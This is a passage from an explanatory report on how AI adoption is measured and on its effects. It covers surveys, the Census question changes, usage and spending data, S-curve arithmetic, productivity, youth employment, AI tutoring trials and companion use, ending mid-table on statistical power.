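| Gallup | February 2026 | 23,717 US employees | AI at work | 50% of employees |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | 1,032 US executives | Any of seven kinds of AI at the firm | 78% of workers are at such firms |
| McKinsey | May to June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one business function | Nearly 90% work at such organisations |

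Weighting alone can more than double an adoption rate. A hypothetical town has 90 small firms with 10 workers each and 10 large firms with 500 each. If 15 percent of the small firms and 60 percent of the large ones use AI, the firm-weighted rate is 19.5 percent. But the firms that use AI employ 3,135 of the town's 5,900 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is 53 percent. If only a third of the workers at those firms use AI, the rate in a survey of workers will be about 18 percent.

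*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18 percent of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by employment. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but employ 56 percent of the workers.

Allen thinks that differences in samples and units of analysis probably explain most of the variation between surveys. The 32 percent figure suggests that the question and the person answering it also matter a great deal. The Atlanta Fed's survey, conducted at about the same time and weighted by employment, found 78 percent. It showed executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and machine learning for data processing, which may have reminded them of uses they would have forgotten. Its figure for large language models alone was still 54 percent. Allen suggests that firms may read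 the Census question as covering only substantial use, and that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use.

Samples also differ in ways that weighting can't fully correct. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites Ramp's index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI by September 2026, when the Census survey found that about 24 percent used it. Ramp's figure covers only its own customers, who chose a particular expense platform and may be keener on new software than other firms.

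Ramp argues that surveys can miss real use when questions are unclear or a technology is spreading quickly. But payment data leaves out free tools and AI features built into other software. In that data, a company of 5,000 people also counts as an adopter if it buys one subscription, even if nobody uses it.

### Changes to the Census question

In September 2023, the Census Bureau began asking businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent to about 10 percent by late 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau changed the question to ask whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and 17.3 percent of businesses answered yes in the first survey with the new wording.

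The new wording covers, for example, a factory whose only AI user is an accountant. Allen finds that the change raised the measured adoption rate in manufacturing by 159 percent, or 7.5 percentage points. In professional services, where the product is often office work, the rate rose by only 47 percent, but this was a larger increase in percentage points, at 10.6. An analyst who joined the old and new series would wrongly conclude that adoption had jumped by more than two-thirds within weeks.

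Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the change to the survey question because much of the country's work takes place in back offices, but it reports that a Census economist opposed the change because it broke the series. The new question gives a better estimate of how many firms use AI, but it prevents comparisons with 2023 to 2025. The Bureau could have preserved those comparisons by asking a random half of firms the old question for a few months and using the difference between the halves to link the series.

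The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed AI. As Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The last survey with the old wording gave 24.6 percent, and the next two gave 24.2 and 25.0 percent.

The small dip is not evidence of a slowdown, because unsure firms stay in the denominator and a firm that switches from "yes" to "do not know" lowers the adoption rate. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms were unsure, up from 10 to 11 percent in late 2025, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise. If 25 percent of firms answer "yes" and 14 percent answer "do not know", the true rate could be between 25 and 39 percent.

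Small changes in this survey's results have misled people before. Willison recalls a September 2025 chart that seemed to show AI use at firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. Measured with the broader question, use at these firms then rose from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 41 percent in October.

### Adoption rate and intensity

A worker who asks a chatbot one question a week and a programmer who runs AI agents all day each count as one user. They can be distinguished by intensity of use, measured in hours, tasks, tokens or money.

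Bick and colleagues' survey measures both how many workers use generative AI and how many work hours it assists. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of workers who had used it in the past week rose from 28.2 to 39.2 percent, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The share of all work hours in which AI assisted rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent. If users work the same average hours as other workers, AI assisted in about 14.5 percent of their working time at the start and 16 percent at the end, when it would have assisted in 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from additional users and the rest from heavier use.

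Surveys agree more closely when they ask about a specific frequency. Gallup found that 50 percent of employees used AI at work in February 2026 and 13 percent used it daily. Bick and colleagues found 41 and 12 percent in November 2025. People may disagree about whether an occasional question to a chatbot counts as using AI for their job, but daily use leaves less room for interpretation.

Even regular use can be light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but use averaged only 1.5 hours a week. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* covers the share of firms using AI, and also the percentage of staff who use it, how often firms use it and what they spend on it. These extra measures matter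 more as the adoption rate rises, because the rate doesn't change when a firm that already uses AI starts using it more.

### Usage logs, tokens and spending

AI developers can observe use directly. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI researchers and academic economists reported that about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or roughly 26 each. Over the previous year, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. A survey about jobs would have missed most of this activity. The study covered only consumer accounts, so it missed companies that build OpenAI's models into their own software.

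The Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with Claude by the task the user wants done. In its first report, from February 2025, computing and mathematical work made up about 37 percent of conversations, although only about 3 percent of US workers have such jobs. This gap reflects who chooses Claude as well as what AI is useful for.

Chat logs are hard to match to jobs because the text of a conversation usually doesn't reveal the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, compared their survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. The shares of use going to each task had no correlation above 0.4 between any two of the four sources. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written material, a task listed for occupations that employ only 2.4 percent of workers. A lawyer's request for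 help with a contract may be put in that category, whereas the survey would record it as drafting legal documents. Logs also leave out people who don't use AI, so they can't provide an adoption rate on their own.

Spending data show how unevenly firms use AI. According to Kharazian, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the median among the top 1 percent was about $10,200. That top 1 percent accounts for 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from Ramp's customers. If these firms doubled their spending on the two companies' products, this revenue would rise by 80 percent, but the adoption rate would not change.

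Spending and token volume can also grow at different rates. In October, AI spending rose 1.65 percent while the average price per million tokens fell 21 percent. If both figures cover the same purchases, firms used about 29 percent more tokens. But more tokens don't always mean more useful work, because a model that reasons at length uses more of them to reach the same answer.

The timing of use is another clue to its intensity. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If agents worked around the clock, each day's share would be about 14 percent. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The weekly pattern is good evidence that demand follows the working week, but weaker evidence of supervision, since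 an agent answering customers' questions would also be busiest on weekdays. Sunday use could also have grown while its share fell, if weekday use grew faster.

### The S-shaped curve

Adoption of a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly while few people know the technology, quickly once many can learn from existing users, and slowly again when few non-users remain. The logistic curve, the simplest version, gives the share of adopters p at time t as

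p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + rt)))

where a sets the starting level and r the speed. The odds of adoption are the share of users divided by the share of non-users, p ÷ (1 − p). Their natural logarithm, called the log-odds, follows a straight line:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + rt.

Suppose 10 percent of firms use a technology and the log-odds rise by 0.8 a year, which multiplies the odds by 2.2 each year.

| Year | Log-odds | Share of firms | Rise in percentage points | Growth in the share |
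|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | 10% | | |
| 1 | −1.40 | 20% | 10 | 98% |
| 2 | −0.60 | 36% | 16 | 79% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 55% | 20 | 55% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 73% | 18 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.80 | 86% | 13 | 17% |

Percentage growth falls from the start, and the rise in points shrinks after the third year, even though the process behind the numbers never changes. Someone reading either column might wrongly conclude that firms were losing interest.

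Comparing an adoption rate directly with an unbounded index such as the ECI is therefore a mistake. If the ECI rose 14 points every year, each ECI point would correspond to 0.7 percentage points of added adoption in the first year, 1.4 in the third and 0.9 in the fifth. The relationship would seem to strengthen and then weaken, which could be mistaken for decoupling. Comparing the ECI with the log-odds of adoption removes this effect.

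The US figures make sense after the same conversion. The table averages six Census Bureau surveys at the start of the period and six at the end, because the Bureau takes six surveys to cover its whole sample.

| Measure | Start | End | Growth in the share per year | Rise in log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey of firms, winter to late summer 2026 | 17.9% | 23.3% | 47% | 0.48 |
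| Bick and colleagues' survey of workers, spring 2025 to spring 2026 | 35.1% | 45.2% | 29% | 0.42 |
| Ramp's payments index, December 2025 to October 2026 | 46.6% | 56.8% | 27% | 0.49 |

Adoption is growing at similar rates in all three series when measured in log-odds, although in percentage terms it seems to be growing much faster in the Census survey than in the other two. The series therefore differ far more in the level of adoption than in its speed. The similarity may be partly luck, because a change in Ramp's method could have raised the growth rate in its series. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explains that the company made the change in 2026 to capture more enterprise spending on OpenAI and Anthropic.

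At a speed of 0.48 a year, the Census rate would take about 2.3 years to go from 25 to 50 percent. That forecast assumes every firm will eventually use AI. If half of all firms never do, the curve flattens at 50 percent, and you can't tell this from early data. A curve with a 50 percent ceiling and a speed of 1.0 would start at 10 percent and reach 20 percent after a year, like the example above, but after three years it would be at 42 percent instead of 55.

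### Comparisons with earlier technologies

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used data spanning two centuries to estimate adoption lags, the years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a given country. The lag averaged 45 years across 15 technologies and 166 countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies. By this standard generative AI spread very fast, since people in much of the world could use ChatGPT within months of its release in November 2022.

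A country that adopts a technology early doesn't necessarily use it heavily. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them.

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared how fast generative AI, the personal computer and the internet spread in the United States. Nearly 40 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI about two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20 percent two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the PC about 20 percent three years after the IBM PC launched in 1981. At work, however, generative AI had spread only about as fast as the PC.

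Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology and the fact that a PC cost far more than access to a chatbot. AI also reached people through phones and internet connections they already had, so the speed of its adoption partly reflects earlier investment in both.

The starting dates are also debatable. Counting from 2020, when developers could first use GPT-3, would more than double the time AI took to reach 40 percent. But hobbyists were buying personal computers in the mid-1970s, so an earlier start would lengthen the PC's time too. The evidence supports the claim that people tried generative AI unusually quickly. Forecasters interested in economic effects also need to know about hours of use, and the evidence doesn't establish that AI use spread through working hours faster than PC use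 did.

### Gaps between countries, firms and occupations

AI adoption varies widely between countries. In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 42 percent of Danish firms used AI, compared with 5 percent of Romanian ones. Anthropic found in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the country's working-age population would predict, while use in Nigeria was a fifth of the predicted level. Eurostat's comparison is more reliable because Eurostat asks firms in every country the same question, whereas Claude use also depends on Claude's market share in each country.

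The EU and US averages in the first table are harder to compare. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but about 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five. In the Census data up to early October 2026, AI use ranged from 21 percent of firms with five to nine employees to 41 percent of those with at least 250. Industries differ even more. At the end of 2025, Allen's figures were 37 percent for the information sector and 8 percent for accommodation and food services.

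For the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick and colleagues showed each worker the ten most important tasks for that worker's occupation and asked which ones the person did and which ones AI helped with. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 percent of workers used AI. But the share of workers using it reached half in only 40 percent of occupations and fewer than 3 percent of tasks. People doing nearly identical work often differ in whether they use AI.

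Capability only partly predicts adoption. Researchers use "exposure scores" to estimate which jobs AI can affect, and these predict between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers use AI less than the scores imply, perhaps because of data-privacy rules or limited technical skills. Workers with more autonomy tend to use it more than predicted.

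Adoption may still deepen without better models. Bick and colleagues find that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that workers whose jobs include a task where AI is common are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that learning to use AI takes a one-time effort, after which people can easily apply it to other tasks. If so, adoption in 2027 will depend partly on how many people learned to use AI in 2026.

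### Whether better models raise adoption

A release that made AI useful to many new customers should produce a jump in the adoption rate. No such jump stands out in the US data, but most of the series couldn't show a small one. Bick and colleagues' survey reaches about 3,500 workers each quarter, so the margin of error on a quarterly change is at least 2.3 percentage points. The quarterly increases since the start of 2025 have been between 1.7 and 3.4 points, and an extra point from a new model would be indistinguishable from sampling error.

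The Census survey is larger, and it does show adoption speeding up in 2026. Adoption averaged 17.9, 18.9, 20.8 and 23.3 percent across successive groups of six surveys. In log-odds, the increase from one group to the next grew from 0.07 to 0.12 and then 0.15, so the S-curve alone can't explain the acceleration. The acceleration began in the spring, when Anthropic's revenue was also rising steeply. But it built up over several months, as it also would if the cause were falling prices or firms learning from each other.

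It is easy to attribute an earlier speed-up to the wrong event. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fits two lines to the old Census series and finds that growth rose from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around 25 August 2024. OpenAI released the first reasoning model on 12 September, after the estimated break, so the speed-up should not be credited to reasoning models. Part of the increase would occur on any S-curve, because with constant log-odds growth a share rises 1.7 times as fast at 7 percent as at 4 percent. Poleg chose the break date by searching the data and describes the result as exploratory.

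New products have a clearer effect on which AI supplier a firm chooses. In October 2026, the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3 percent, and Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points to 44.8 percent. Overall adoption rose by only 1 point, so many of the new customers must already have been paying another AI company. An analyst who looked only at one developer's customer numbers would overestimate how much new models expand the market.

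Laboratories could provide a better test by giving a new model to a random group of business customers a month before the others. If the first group's use grew faster during that month, the model would be the likely cause. Tokens and hours should respond before the adoption rate, because existing customers can do more with a better model immediately. A firm that has never used AI may first have to hear about the model, approve it and train its staff.

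## Measuring effects on output, jobs and daily life

Adoption rates show how many people use AI, but not how their work or lives would differ without it. Researchers can't observe this counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, and much of the disagreement about AI's effects comes from different ways of doing so.

### What would have happened without AI

In the first half of 2025, investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP but 92 percent of GDP growth, according to calculations by Furman that Fortune (2025) reported. The 92 percent doesn't measure how much of the growth AI caused. Furman noted that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other sectors would have grown faster. In very rough terms, that might have made up for about half of what the boom added.

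To study jobs, researchers usually build a comparison group from exposure scores. In one of the most widely used scores, published by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues in 2024, a task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so. Suppose a model alone could halve the time for three of an occupation's ten equally important tasks, and a model with extra software could do so for another four. The occupation's score is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.5.

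Brookings, a US think tank, describes several prominent studies that join such scores to employment records and look for a correlation. The usual estimate is

effect = change in exposed jobs − change in less exposed jobs.

If employment falls 4 percent in occupations exposed to AI and rises 3 percent in the others, the estimated effect is −7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if employment would have grown at the same rate in both groups without AI. A rise in interest rates, for example, might hurt software companies more than hospitals.

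AI can also affect the comparison group. Suppose 100 young people would have worked in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed ones, but ten would-be programmers become electricians instead. Employment is then 18 percent lower in the exposed jobs (90 people) than in the others (110), even though all 200 people have jobs.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI at random, so the people who get it and those who don't should otherwise be alike. But a trial can miss effects on people outside it. If researchers gave half of a town's job seekers an AI tool for writing applications, that half might find more work only by taking jobs the others would have got. Giving the tool to everyone might then create no extra jobs. National totals include these knock-on effects, but we can't observe the same economy without AI for comparison.

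### The effect of building AI

Furman estimates that the data-centre buildout has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The estimate comes from simulating the economy with and without the extra spending in FRB/US, a model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman assumes that 75 percent of this spending goes on imports. Trade data suggest the share could be higher, which would make the effect smaller.

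The boom in AI-related shares has added about as much as the buildout, because people spend more when their investments rise in value. Together, the two have raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Neither figure includes any gain from using AI at work.

Over the same period, private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Higher interest rates caused by the boom may explain part of this fall, but the figures alone can't show how much.

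The simulation may understate the total effect. Furman warns in *What If* that FRB/US tends to show small responses to any change, partly because it captures offsetting effects that simpler models miss and partly because its estimates come from calmer times. Furman recommends checking the results against other models.

### The effect of using AI

If AI makes people better at their work, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should rise. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first official estimate for that quarter, an annual growth rate of 3.6 percent. A month later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9 percent, the highest since the third quarter of 2020.

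That revision shows how much small errors can change quarterly growth rates. An annual rate of 4.9 percent means growth of about 1.2 percent within the quarter, so an error of 0.3 percent in measured output changes the annual rate by more than a percentage point. Growth over four quarters is steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 2.1 percent in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and the revised estimate is 2.4 percent.

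Whether 2.4 percent is fast depends on the baseline. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown 2.3 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and 2.2 percent since 1947. It is now about 5 percent higher than it would be if the previous cycle's pace had continued. But ChatGPT appeared almost three years into the faster period. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026) reports an interview in which Furman guessed that AI had added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, or roughly a tenth of that 5 percent.

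Economists disagree even about how fast productivity grew in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argued that a productivity liftoff had begun after growth doubled that year (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Before official figures were available, The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimated 2025 growth at about 1.9 percent, just below the long-run average.

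Labour productivity can also rise for reasons unrelated to better methods. Workers may have more equipment, or employers may use their existing staff and machines more fully. Total factor productivity removes the contribution of equipment:

growth in total factor productivity = growth in output per hour − capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour.

If output per hour grows 2.5 percent, capital per hour grows 3 percent and capital earns 40 percent of income, total factor productivity grows 1.3 percent. Full calculations also adjust for workers' skills. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version that removes the effect of changes in how intensively firms use workers and equipment. That measure grew 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, according to CSIS, while labour productivity grew about 2.5 percent.

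This is the best evidence against a large national gain from AI so far, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. Total factor productivity is what remains after subtracting the other contributions to output growth, so errors in measuring any of them affect it too. Also, when a company installs chips before it has customers for them, capital rises immediately but output rises only later.

The expected productivity gain can be roughly estimated from hours of AI use. In Bick and colleagues' survey, the share of US work hours in which workers used AI rose by 2.2 percentage points between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If AI made each of those hours 20 percent more productive, and no bottleneck reduced the gain, output per hour would have risen by 0.2 × 2.2, or 0.44 percent, over that time. This is about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is smaller than the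 latest revision to annual growth.

#### Evidence from firms and industries

Surveys of firms can reveal productivity gains that don't show up in national totals. In early 2026 the Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed about 7,000 firms with at least 20 employees. Genre and Parpais (2026) report that 31 percent of the firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Since 67 percent of firms used it, that is about 21 percent of all the firms. If the firms with gains were typical in size and had become 5 percent more productive, output per hour across all the firms would be about 1 percent higher.

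The 5 percent figure is only an illustration, and managers' impressions are weaker evidence than measured output. A manager may notice that staff write reports faster without knowing whether the firm sells more. Genre and Parpais also found that the firms expect larger productivity gains over the next three years, along with a moderately negative effect on employment.

Computer programming is one industry where an effect may already be visible. The French statistics office, INSEE (2026), finds that employment in programming has turned down over the past two years in both France and the United States while the industry's value added has been rising, so output per worker has increased. AI is an obvious possible cause, but software companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told 冯 that large technology companies were using AI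 as an excuse for layoffs that corrected this overhiring.

### The effect on jobs

Higher productivity doesn't have to reduce employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), explains that AI can replace workers in some tasks but can also make firms more productive, which may increase demand for labour. The Treasury considers the net effect on employment still uncertain.

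#### Young workers in US payroll data

The most influential evidence of lost jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The paper uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The data follow the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and cover 3.5 to 5 million employees. To show earlier trends, the paper also uses a set of firms with records going back to 2018.

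One study sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

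The gap comes from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs are no more likely than before to leave or lose them. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where people use it mainly to help with tasks they still do themselves. A general slowdown in office work does not easily explain this pattern.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives their estimates for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

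| Adjustment | Estimated gap | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, but adjusting for education halves it. The market for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, and exposed jobs employ many graduates. Or AI may replace the kind of formal knowledge that people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. Exposed occupations and graduate occupations overlap too much to tell from the data which explanation is right.

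Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. By November 2022 the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their earlier relative position, so the later fall isn't just a return to normal. But the two groups could diverge again for reasons other than AI. The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

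Some of the 19 percent may reflect young people choosing less exposed jobs, as in the electrician example, since total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell by only 1.9 percent. But employment grew in every older age group, so movement between occupations can't explain all of the 19 percent.

Total employment can be healthy despite this gap. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the exposed jobs at the start. Even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would equal just over 1 percent of the sample's employment, spread over three and a half years.

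#### Evidence from other countries

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

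Statistics Canada was more sceptical in November, finding little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics reported the same month that hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. This points to a cause that affects young workers more generally.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours, and used differences in employers' chatbot policies to estimate the effect of adoption. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1 percent.

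| Country | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | More and less exposed occupations | Employment of people aged 22 to 25 | 19 percent gap |
| France | More and less exposed occupations | Permanent hires of young people | Larger fall in exposed jobs |
| France | Firms with and without intensive AI use | Total employment | No significant difference |
| Canada | More and less exposed occupations | Youth hiring | Little evidence of an AI effect |
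| Denmark | Workers with different exposure to chatbots at work | Earnings and hours | No significant effect |

#### Why the results differ

Hiring can fall sharply without changing the number of employees. Suppose a firm with 1,000 workers normally hires 150 people a year and loses 150. If it hires 120 and 120 leave, hiring has dropped by a fifth but the firm still has 1,000 workers. This is close to what Bergeaud and colleagues found in France, where contract terminations declined along with hiring. People looking for a first job then find fewer openings, even though people with jobs keep them.

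The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it could easily miss this effect. It also compared workers within exposed occupations. If every employer in an occupation hired fewer beginners because of AI, whether or not its own staff used chatbots, the comparison would show no difference. A study that compares whole occupations would pick up the change, along with everything else that happened to those occupations.

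The Danish surveys also ended in 2024, before firms had the AI agents of 2026, while the US data run to June 2026 and show a widening gap. An effect that was near zero in Denmark in 2024 could be larger there now.

Rising interest rates are the main alternative explanation for the early part of the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and companies that depend on investment cut back on hiring. A hiring freeze hurts young people most whatever its cause, so the contrast between younger and older workers doesn't by itself show that AI is the cause. The US estimate hardly changes after adjusting for interest rates, and the gap kept growing long after rates peaked, so rates are unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, the adjustment depends on how accurately each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates was measured.

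The same technology could also have different effects depending on national conditions. Researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom and the United States, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. But Canada's general decline in youth hiring would make any additional effect of AI harder to detect there. A convincing international comparison would use the same exposure scores, age groups and outcomes in every country.

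#### The missing white-collar jobs

A report from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The report attributes the gap to people firms never hired and suggests AI as a possible cause.

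White-collar jobs fell by 700,000 while the rest of the economy added jobs. The 1.5 million gap also depends on a forecast. If there were 60 million white-collar jobs at the start of 2020, lowering the assumed growth rate by 0.4 percentage points a year would cut the 2026 forecast by roughly 1.6 million jobs, eliminating the gap. An ageing population or slower growth in demand for office work could easily make that much difference.

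AI is also a poor explanation for the start of the decline, because few firms were using it in 2023. It could have contributed much more since then. To test this, researchers could compare white-collar occupations that differ in exposure to AI but were similarly affected by interest rates and pandemic overhiring.

### Learning and companionship

GDP leaves out much of what people do with AI at home. Useful advice from a free chatbot doesn't raise GDP, and it lowers GDP if it replaces a paid consultation. Researchers therefore need to measure other outcomes, such as test scores or loneliness, to see how AI affects daily life.

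#### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials in schools and universities give the clearest causal evidence, but their results conflict. They measure effects in standard deviations, which describe how widely students' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that pupils who used a tutor based on Google's Gemini models for eight weeks, led by their teachers, improved in mathematics by more than pupils usually do in a year. Stronger pupils benefited most, so the tutor may also have widened the gap between stronger and weaker pupils.

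In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor. The gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without the tutor. Pupils seldom used the tutor, although it was available.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses, taught by 30 instructors at a US university, and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. That would move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

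These trials differed in the students' ages, the product, the outcome and the teaching students would otherwise have received. We can't conclude from them that a teacher's guidance makes AI tutoring work, although the result from Sierra Leone fits that idea. They do show that a capable model is not enough to improve learning.

How much students use a tutor can matter as much as how good it is. If use is voluntary and non-users are unaffected, the average effect of offering the tutor is

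share of students who use it × average effect on users.

Suppose half of a school's pupils use an AI tutor and gain 0.20 standard deviations each. The average gain across all pupils is 0.10. If a better model raises the gain per user to 0.30 but only 30 percent of pupils use it, the average falls to 0.09. A better model could even reduce the gain per user, for example if pupils let it solve problems they would otherwise have solved themselves.

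To measure how much a better model adds to learning, researchers could randomly assign classes an older or a newer model, and separately vary whether teachers guide its use. If the newer model helped only in the guided classes, a forecaster would know not to expect higher benchmark scores to raise learning unless teaching also changed.

#### AI companions and loneliness

A Gallup study covered more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026). Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness.

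This is a correlation, and it could arise even if AI companions had no effect on loneliness. Suppose 20 percent of young people are lonely to begin with, and half of the lonely ones try an AI companion, compared with 29 percent of the others. About a third of all young people will then be users. About 30 percent of users will be lonely, twice the 15 percent among non-users, only because lonely people were more likely to start.

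AI companions could increase loneliness by taking time from friends, or reduce it by helping shy people practise conversation. About 93 percent of the young people surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI hadn't entirely replaced friends for most of them. A survey that followed the same people over time could show whether loneliness came before or after they began using AI. A trial that asked a random half of users to stop for a month would give better evidence of cause.

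### How large an effect each indicator could detect

A study that finds no significant effect may be too imprecise to detect one. A standard test will detect a true effect about 80 percent of the time if the effect is 2.8 times the estimate's standard error (its typical random error).

For national productivity, suppose annual growth usually varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its average, and an analyst compares three years of widespread AI use with the 12 years before. The standard error of the difference is

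1.5 × √(1/12 + 1/3) = 0.97 points.

AI would therefore have to raise growth by about 2.7 percentage points a year for the effect to be reliably detectable. The table applies the same rule to other indicators. The Danish standard error is a rough estimate based on the effects the study could rule out, the tutoring trial is hypothetical, and the loneliness figure assumes a simple random sample of 16,000 people, a third of whom use AI companions.

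| Indicator | Standard error | Effect it would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| US productivity growth, three years against 12 | 0.97 points a year | 2.7 points a year |
| Young workers' employment gap, no adjustments | 3.6 points | 10 points |
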